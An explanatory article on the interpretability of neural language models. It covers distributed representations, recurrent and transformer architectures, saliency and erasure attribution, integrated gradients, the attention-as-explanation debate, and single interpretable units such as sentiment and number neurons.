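# Why compositional neural models of language are hard to interpret

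## What are these models, and what would count as explaining one?

A neural language model is a program that converts text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many steps of arithmetic, and produces an output, such as a probability for every possible next word or a verdict on whether a film review is favourable. Nobody writes the rules it follows. Engineers choose the network's structure and training procedure, and training sets the numbers used in the arithmetic. Interpretability is the attempt to find out what the trained network computes and why it produces its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this work to the 1980s and early 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton studied what the units of a network had learned to encode and Jeffrey Elman plotted how a network's internal state changed as it took in a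 sentence word by word.

### Why word meanings have to combine

The principle of compositionality holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes it as a presupposition of most present-day semantics. Its defenders point out that people understand new sentences, and that anyone who understands "the cat chased the dog" can usually understand "the dog chased the cat". Its opponents point to expressions whose meaning shifts with the speaker's intentions or the setting, although no single part shifts in the same way. Whichever side is right about human languages, a model that has to handle new sentences needs some way to build their meaning from familiar words.

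The principle doesn't specify the rule of combination. Simple addition fails because the effect of "not" depends on the word that follows it. Suppose every word has a score for how favourable it is, with "good" at +2 and "bad" at −2, and the score of a phrase is the sum of its words' scores. For "not good" to be unfavourable, "not" must score below −2. For "not bad" to be mild praise, as it usually is, "not" must score above +2. No number satisfies both conditions. Letting "not" flip the sign of the next word's score would make "not bad" exactly as favourable as "good", and few English speakers use it that way.

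Small networks seem to learn some of this. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) trained networks to judge the sentiment of film reviews and plotted their internal vectors for short phrases. "Not good" and "not nice" were among the negative words. "Not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, an asymmetry that linguists had already described in English. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was not applying one fixed transformation for "not". A few phrases on a two-dimensional plot are weak evidence for that, but the arithmetic above suggests that a network limited to one fixed transformation would get these phrases wrong.

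### Words as vectors

Before neural networks became standard, the usual tool for a task like this was a classifier built on features that people had chosen, such as parts of speech, names, the shapes of words, and syntactic relations. Training gave each feature a weight. Anyone could look up a weight, such as −3 for "contains the word *hate*", and add up the weights of the features present in a review to see why the classifier had marked it as negative. Individual weights could mislead when two features tended to occur together, but each weight still belonged to a named feature.

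A neural model starts from a table that gives each word a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Li and colleagues used 60 numbers per word, while a vector in a large transformer can have tens of thousands. Training adjusts these numbers along with everything else in the network, and nobody assigns a meaning to any individual number.

A set of numbers can represent a word in two basic ways, and *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard account of both. In a local representation, each unit (one coordinate of the vector) stands for one item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps encode many items.

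| Word | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| bad | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| cat | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| dog | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, an active third unit means "cat". In the distributed code, the first unit is on for "good" and "bad", so one might label it "adjective", and the fourth is on for "cat" and "dog", so one might label it "animal". But the second unit is on for "good" and "cat", and no sensible label covers both. The code still works, because "good" is the only word that switches on both the first and second units. Hinton and colleagues say that each unit in a distributed code stands for a set of items, and that the item represented is the one that the active units' sets have in common.

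A distributed code is awkward, but it gives a network more capacity. With four on/off units, a local code can represent only four words, while a distributed code has sixteen possible patterns. A distributed code can also be more precise. Hinton and colleagues considered $n$ units, each of which responds to a region of radius $r$ in a $k$-dimensional space, and showed that the accuracy with which the active units locate a point grows as $n\,r^{k-1}$. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each unit less precise but the whole code $2^5 = 32$ times more accurate, provided only a few points need encoding at once. Distributed codes also generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from all the units active for "chimpanzee" change. Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's predictions about gorillas change too.

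All of this helps performance but makes the units harder to interpret. Hinton and colleagues saw a version of this problem. People who wire up a network by hand, with one unit per concept, feel that they understand it, but that understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

### Recurrent networks

An embedding covers one word. To cover a sentence, a recurrent network takes the words one at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, which it updates at each step:

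$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the word at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state computed from the words before it. In the simplest version, $f$ is $\tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$, where $W$ and $V$ are learned matrices that stay the same at every step and $\tanh$ maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. For "not good", the network computes $h_1$ from "not" and then $h_2 = \tanh(W h_1 + V x_{\text{good}})$. A classifier uses the final hidden state as its summary of the whole sentence.

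Because of the squashing, a word's effect depends on the words before it. If "not" has already pushed a unit close to its limit, "good" can hardly push it further in the same direction. This gives the network a way to handle negation, but it also means that the final vector does not divide into separate contributions from each word.

Plain recurrent networks have trouble holding on to what matters over many words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second running vector, the cell $c_t$, and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales another vector, unit by unit. In the standard form, which *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) also uses, the equations are:

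$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit, and every $W$, $V$ and $b$ is learned in training. The network computes candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$ from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f_t$ (unrelated to the function $f$ above) sets how much of the old cell survives, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. A unit whose forget gate stays at 0.9 for ten words keeps about 35% of what it held at the start, compared with about 90%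 if the gate stays at 0.99.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell and only two gates (*A Comparison of Adaptation Techniques and Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, 2018). The update gate sets how far new content replaces the old state, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into that new content. On music and speech data, *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) found that the LSTM and the GRU both outperformed the plain $\tanh$ unit, but could not determine which of the two was better. In the film-review experiments of Li and colleagues, the plain network correctly classified 85.0% of sentences as positive or negative, and the LSTM 87.0%. But gates also make words multiply one another's effects, because each gate depends on the current word and on everything before it.

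### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep a separate vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) instead of a single running state. Each vector starts as the token's embedding, and a stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. In the attention part, several attention heads work in parallel. For position $i$, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights $a_{i,j}$ that sum to one, and adds $\sum_j a_{i,j}\, x_j W$ to the vector at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W$ is a learned matrix. A head can thus carry information about "not" to the position of "bad". The feedforward part then applies a nonlinear function to each position's vector separately and adds the result. Because both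 parts only add, the vector at any point is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream.

The same word therefore has a different vector at every layer and every position. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces 1,920 vectors for a sentence of 20 tokens, in addition to the 20 embeddings. A recurrent network with one layer produces 20 hidden states for the same sentence. The vector at the position of "bad" also represents more than the word "bad". Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about other tokens.

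*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the additive design makes it easy to split the model's final score for a word into one term for each attention head, one for each feedforward block and one for the original embedding. But each term depends, through nonlinear functions, on what earlier layers produced, so the split shows how much a component added to the score without explaining why it added that much.

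### What people mean by an explanation

Suppose a model rates "The film was not bad" as favourable and someone asks why. Researchers call at least three different things an explanation.

One kind of explanation describes what a vector contains. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states and finds that the state after "bad" is enough to predict whether the sentence contains a negation. But the model may not use that information to reach its verdict. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) points out that a probe can be highly accurate on information the model never uses.

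Another kind of explanation is attribution, which identifies the inputs that mattered. The simplest method is to delete a word, such as "not", and record how far the probability of a favourable verdict falls. Barez and colleagues consider such methods useful for debugging and a first audit, but a list of influential words does not show what the model did with them.

A causal account goes further and identifies the internal quantities that produced the output. To support one, a researcher has to change those quantities deliberately. If some part of the hidden state carries the negation, then replacing it with the value it takes for "The film was bad" should make the verdict unfavourable and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that both examines a model's internals and tests causal claims about them. They caution that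 showing that an intervention changes the behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. Causal accounts also take a lot of work to produce, and the ones researchers have produced so far are often incomplete.

Any of these explanations can convince people and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the forecast.

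An explanation can help people without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs, but there is no settled way to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language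 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to the next.

One of those assumptions, that different parts of the input contribute independently, bears directly on language. Jacovi and Goldberg note that it underlies the methods behind heat maps, a popular form of explanation that colours each word by its importance. The phrase "not bad" violates it, because "not" changes the effect of "bad". This is the first of three obstacles to explaining compositional models. Words interact nonlinearly as the network processes them, so there may be no correct share of the output to assign to each. The second obstacle is that information is spread over many units, which may together hold more features than there are dimensions (known as superposition) and must also encode who did what to whom. The third is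 that a plot or heat map can look convincing without showing what caused the output.

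## What do plots and heat maps reveal, and what do they miss?

A hidden state with 60 or 150 units is a point in a space with too many dimensions to see directly, so researchers sometimes plot it in fewer dimensions and check which words land near each other. Elman did this with small recurrent networks between 1989 and 1991, and many of the doubts people later had about heat maps also apply to his plots.

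### Elman's maps of hidden states

Elman (1990) trained a network with 150 hidden units only to predict the next word in 10,000 program-generated sentences. Each sentence had two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate". Each word had its own on/off input unit, so the inputs did not encode which words were nouns or which nouns named animals. Elman then averaged the hidden states for each word over all its occurrences and ran a clustering program, which joins the most similar vectors first, then similar groups, until all the words are in one tree. One main branch held the verbs and the other the nouns. Within the noun branch, humans, animals, food and breakable objects each had their own branch.

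Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree by itself. A recurrent network's hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow similar words, so their average hidden states could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all of the more than 27,000 individual states instead of their averages. The tree kept its shape, and no occurrence of one word fell into another word's branch. This addresses the problem with averaging, but separating what the network had learned from the effect of word order would require clustering the states of an untrained network in the same way.

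A tree also leaves out the order in which the states occur. In 1991 Elman used principal component analysis (PCA) to study a network with 70 hidden units that processed sentences with relative clauses. PCA replaces the units with new axes, each a weighted combination of all the units. The states vary most along the first axis, and each later axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Elman chose PCA because an interesting property in a distributed code may not correspond to any single unit.

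Elman ran the network on "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", and plotted the second principal component word by word. The two curves separate at the first noun, stay apart through the relative clause, and meet after the main verb, when no later word depends on whether the subject was singular. In a plot of components 1 and 11, the path for a relative clause has the same shape as the path for the main clause, but is shifted. That pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding.

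The curves are good evidence that the state carries the subject's number for as long as the grammar requires it, but only circumstantial evidence that the network uses this component to choose the verb, because Elman observed the states without altering them. He also had to search for the right axes. A plot of only the two largest components would not have shown the pattern in component 11. PCA is linear, so, as Elman acknowledged, it may give an incomplete picture of a network whose next step combines the components nonlinearly.

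### Plotting negation and intensity

Li and colleagues, who found "not bad" plotted among the negative words, asked similar questions about sentiment. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from 11,855 film-review sentences. They trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which combines one LSTM running left to right with another running right to left.

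| Model | Accuracy, five labels | Accuracy, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

Their first heat maps show each phrase as a strip of 60 coloured bars, one per unit. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened a few bars. Adding "not" reversed the colour of some others, though less clearly.

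Li and colleagues made their two-dimensional plots with t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It converts the distances between vectors into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges points on a plane so that their probabilities match as closely as possible. Close neighbours mostly stay close, but the gap between two distant clusters means little. On these plots, adding "although it had bad acting" moved "I like the movie" towards the negative region, while adding a concession to "I hate the movie" hardly moved it.

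The position of "not bad" has more than one possible explanation. The network may treat the phrase as mildly negative. Or the hidden state may record that the network has read "not", which would put "not bad" close to "not good" and "not nice" whatever sentiment the network assigns to each. The plot can't distinguish between these explanations, but the classifier's output for "not bad" would at least show the sentiment assigned to it.

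### Saliency, and a sentence that defeats it

A plot of hidden states shows where a phrase ended up and not which words put it there. To find the words, Li and colleagues adapted a method from computer vision. Let $S_c(e)$ be the model's score for class $c$, where $e$ is the embeddings of all the input words strung together. The score is a complicated nonlinear function, but close to the actual input $e_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a straight line:

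$$S_c(e) \approx S_c(e_0) + w^\top (e - e_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\right|_{e_0}$$

Collecting the constant terms into $b = S_c(e_0) - w^\top e_0$ gives

$$S_c(e) \approx w^\top e + b$$

This has the form of an older kind of classifier with one weight per input. The saliency of each coordinate is the size of its weight, $|w_i|$. Every word therefore gets 60 scores, which form one row of a heat map.

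The approximation holds only near $e_0$, and swapping one word for another usually moves much farther than that. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so we can't tell whether a word counted for or against the model's decision.

The maps look right on easy sentences. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency at "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none anywhere else. In a longer version ending in "that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out, but the plain network also had considerable saliency on words unrelated to sentiment.

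Li and colleagues then tested the plain network on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". It correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive. The first clause therefore changed the classification from positive to very negative. Yet the saliency map highlighted only the second clause and gave the first low saliency. Anyone looking at the map would wrongly conclude that the network had lost the first clause by the time it reached the end.

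Both facts can hold because a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change. If the score has levelled off (saturated), changing "hate" slightly does nothing, while removing the whole clause changes the score a great deal. The second clause has high saliency because small changes there would move the score, possibly because "interesting" counted against the verdict. The map is wrong as a list of causes, though it may accurately record sensitivity to small changes.

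This problem also affects maps that look right. For the same sentence, the LSTM's map emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's map emphasised parts of both clauses. Li and colleagues attributed the LSTM's success to a sharper focus on important words. But a sharper map is weak evidence that a network relies on fewer words if saliency can miss a clause that determines the prediction.

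Sensible-looking maps are also easy to produce. Li and colleagues tried another measure, the distance between each word's embedding and the sentence's average embedding, and it picked out the sentiment words as well. Shuffling the sentence would leave every word's score unchanged, so the map can't show how the network combined the words.

### Deleting words

Running the network without the first clause, the check that exposed the problem, is an attribution method in its own right. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, made it systematic. They criticised first-derivative saliency, which Jiwei Li had helped introduce to language, for assuming that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. Their alternative deletes one word and measures how much worse the model does. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label,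 the importance of word $w$ is in effect

$$I(w) = \frac{L_{\text{without } w} - L}{L}$$

averaged over the sentences that contain it. Deleting "masterpiece" gave a score of 104 for the bidirectional LSTM, 32 for the LSTM and 3.3 for the plain network. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky thought the gates probably made LSTMs better at focusing on words that carry sentiment. Part of the gap may come from the formula, because dividing by $L$ inflates the score when the model was already nearly certain. A fall in the correct label's probability from 99% to 35% scores about 104, while a fall from 80% to 28%, which is the same in proportion, scores less than 5.

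Unlike saliency, the score has a sign, which is useful for finding errors. In the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90, so deleting it removed 90% of the loss. The praise in the second half had pushed the network toward the wrong label. Other words with strongly negative scores came from phrases such as "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where a usually negative word forms part of a compliment.

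Erasure measures the effect of a word's absence, which is closer to what people mean by a cause. But it can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word, recomputing the importances each time, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This reduced one question about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla from "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, the shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. People's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on such questions, while the model's answers by construction did not change.

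The heat maps also changed as Feng and colleagues deleted words. In "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they deleted a single word that the heat map had ranked least important. They warn that a heat map is misleading unless the model computes a weighted sum of its words.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" attributes models' confident predictions on nonsensical shortened inputs partly to overconfidence, since training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. After extra training that rewarded uncertainty on shortened inputs, the average shortened SQuAD question grew to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Part of the explanation's apparent failure was therefore a fault in the model.

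### Adding up derivatives along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) still uses the derivative, but takes it at many points instead of one. The motivating example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so plain saliency gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and the output has changed from 0 to 1.

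Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as all-zero embeddings for text, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, averaging the derivative on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The credits always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Applied to the sentence about the film, the method would detect influence that the derivative at the end point misses, but completeness doesn't guarantee that it would credit the right clause.

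How to share credit among inputs remains partly a matter of choice. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value, an older method from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders. The output changes only when the second input is switched on, so each input gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective". They had turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural test input.

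### The dispute over attention weights

Some networks produce weights that can be plotted directly as a heat map. In the recurrent models at the centre of this dispute, a bidirectional LSTM computes a hidden state $h_t$ for each word, and an attention layer gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to one. The classifier receives only the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, so a heat map that colours each word by its weight can look like an explanation of the classifier's output.

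Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They measured agreement using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the average $\tau$ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, agreement with gradients was about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, agreement with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

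That contrast fits their explanation for the low agreement. Each hidden state in a bidirectional LSTM can draw on every word in the text, so a large weight at "waste" applies to a mixture of the whole review. The heat map displays that weight as if it belonged to one word.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether the attention weights mattered by holding the hidden states fixed and shuffling the weights 100 times for each text. The output often barely changed. The paper also searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few telling words determine the prediction and changing the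 weights did change the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the agreement results convincing but objected to the search. The search detaches the weights from the trained component that computes them and picks new ones separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights while preserving a single output number, and it would be surprising if it failed. They also argued that finding another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

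They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. This lowered F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles. They dropped AG News and the other news dataset because, they argued, attention can't explain much where a model doesn't need it.

Then they gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours, and measured how well it did.

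| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Stanford Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial LSTM in the last row replaced the text-by-text search with a single network trained to reproduce the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. On IMDB, one such network reached an F1 of 0.906 with an average divergence from the original weights of 0.405, where the maximum is about 0.693. But on most datasets, changing the attention reduced the match with the original's predictions more than the earlier search had suggested, and the resulting weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network.

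The table shows that the original weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but it doesn't establish that the LSTM relied on those words for its own predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept much of this, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations and say that their adversarial networks should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

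Later work did not settle the remaining questions about attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that very different weights might be either a trick or a legitimate alternative when nobody knows which explanations are plausible for a dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different weights on question answering and on inference between sentences, so the result may not extend beyond classification. The background section of *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes attention-based attribution as simple but often unreliable, and gradients and perturbations as stronger signals.

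### Testing the methods against one another

Saliency methods can differ on which words mattered to a prediction. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, compared the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. The three methods gave three different heat maps for a transformer that predicted "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe".

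They measured plausibility using grammatical agreement. If a model predicts a plural verb, a plural noun in the text should score higher than any singular noun. To measure faithfulness, they replaced words in ways that should not change the model's reasoning, such as "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy", and computed the correlation between the old and new scores. The table gives results for verb agreement in newspaper text and for word replacement in sentences where the model predicted a feminine pronoun.

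| Method | Passes grammar test, LSTM | Passes grammar test, transformer | Correlation after replacement, LSTM | Correlation after replacement, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 45.2% | 55.1% | 0.447 | 0.545 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 84.2% | 0.560 | 0.775 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.6% | 73.4% | 0.735 | 0.542 |

Integrated gradients performed best for the LSTM and SmoothGrad for the transformer. Ding and Koehn also trained a smaller copy of each model to imitate it and compared the heat maps of the two. For the LSTM with SmoothGrad, the correlation on the same pronoun sentences was 0.071, although the copy had only one layer fewer. That number is hard to interpret, because a network can imitate another's outputs while computing them differently. The grammar test results are also hard to interpret. In one case all three methods highlighted a singular noun that was not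 the verb's subject, but the model may have relied on that noun. Ding and Koehn advise testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain, since even small changes in configuration can change the results.

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, so a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through text the model generated in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through that text. In perturbation tests of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples from two datasets, this method beat direct attribution from prompt to answer in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The result is a good reason to include the intermediate text, but the tests only compare the two methods and don't show how closely either matches the model's actual computation.

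The tests used to judge the faithfulness of these scores also have problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent, including one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients passes that test automatically because of its completeness property. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that a common test can compare methods unfairly when their scores have different averages. Its corrected version keeps the same expected amount of the input for every method.

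*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to meet two conditions. First, its scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes, and second, the model's training must have covered inputs like the altered ones. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes. Deletion fails the second because models are not usually trained on text with words removed, which is much the same reason a model could treat the single word "did" as a question about Tesla.

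*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) is the most direct recent check of attribution against interventions, though it scores features inside a model instead of words. It compares SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with integrated gradients and other scores. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of learned directions. Xie and Al-Moubayed removed or strengthened features and measured the effect on the language model's output. They also tested whether attribution could locate a known difference in sentiment between paired texts. Guessing would score 0.5, and attribution scored 0.792 when the difference was something added but only 0.520 when it was something deleted. Attribution could therefore easily miss an explanation that depends on what a text leaves out. Xie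 and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for a causal test. The sentence about the film supports the same conclusion, because its heat map proved misleading only when someone ran the network without the first clause.

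## Why can the numbers in a vector not be read one by one?

A distributed code makes it impossible to explain a hidden state in the simplest way, by listing what each unit encodes. But a network does not have to use a distributed code for everything, and training sometimes produces units with an obvious role.

### Units with a clear role

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They then coloured the text by the value of a single LSTM cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the condition of an "if" statement. One quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although training carried error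 signals back through only 100.

These were the best examples. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of the cells in such networks had learned something this recognisable, and a large share did nothing that anyone could interpret. The colouring also shows only that a cell's value correlates with quotation marks, so the network might close its quotations by some other means.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found stronger evidence that a single unit can be interpretable. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon reviews, without any sentiment labels. They then fitted a sentiment classifier to the network's final state, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and found one unit that was highly predictive of sentiment. On IMDB film reviews,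 a threshold on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews, the reviews were positive or negative respectively, though some of the negative ones still contained praise.

That intervention shows that the unit affects the output. The two accuracy figures show only that the other 4,095 units add little information about sentiment beyond what this unit provides. Radford and colleagues took the figures to suggest that almost all of the network's information about sentiment was in this one unit, but the others could still hold copies of the same information. Testing this would require classifying the reviews without the sentiment unit.

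In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed units in this way to study grammatical number. Their network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict words in Wikipedia. After "the boy near the cars", it should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet". They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. Only two of these removals reduced accuracy on the hardest sentences to about 50%, the same as guessing.

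| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

Here "little change" means a fall of less than 10%. Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. Each unit's input gate opens at the subject and then closes, so "cars" cannot overwrite what the cell holds. The forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. A third unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the main verb, and its connections push the forget gates of both number units toward 1 and their input gates toward 0. This unit shows both when and where the network holds on to the number. Lakretz and colleagues found the same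 main results in networks trained from other random starting points.

On simple sentences, though, removing any single unit did not lower accuracy much. Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988. It worked for a few words after the subject, but at "cars" it was wrong almost every time, because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Ten units in the second layer switched this way, and removing all ten together did lower accuracy on simple sentences. The network thus encoded number in two ways, in single units and across many units, and removing units one at a time revealed only the first.

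### The choice of axes

Number units like these are more than anyone can count on, because in many parts of a network the axes are arbitrary. Take a hidden state with two units and two features. Let "plural" be the vector $(1, 0)$ and "past tense" the vector $(0, 1)$, so that each feature has its own unit. Now rotate everything by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

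"Plural" becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ and "past tense" becomes $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The first unit now rises for plurals and falls for the past tense, and the second unit rises for both. But suppose the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$. If we replace $W$ with $W R^{-1}$, then

$$(W R^{-1})(R h) = W h$$

and every output is the same as before. A unit in the next layer that detected plurals with the weights $(1, 0)$ now uses $(0.71, 0.71)$, which still gives 1 for "plural" and 0 for "past tense". Training adjusts a network only by its outputs, so it has no reason to arrive at the readable version.

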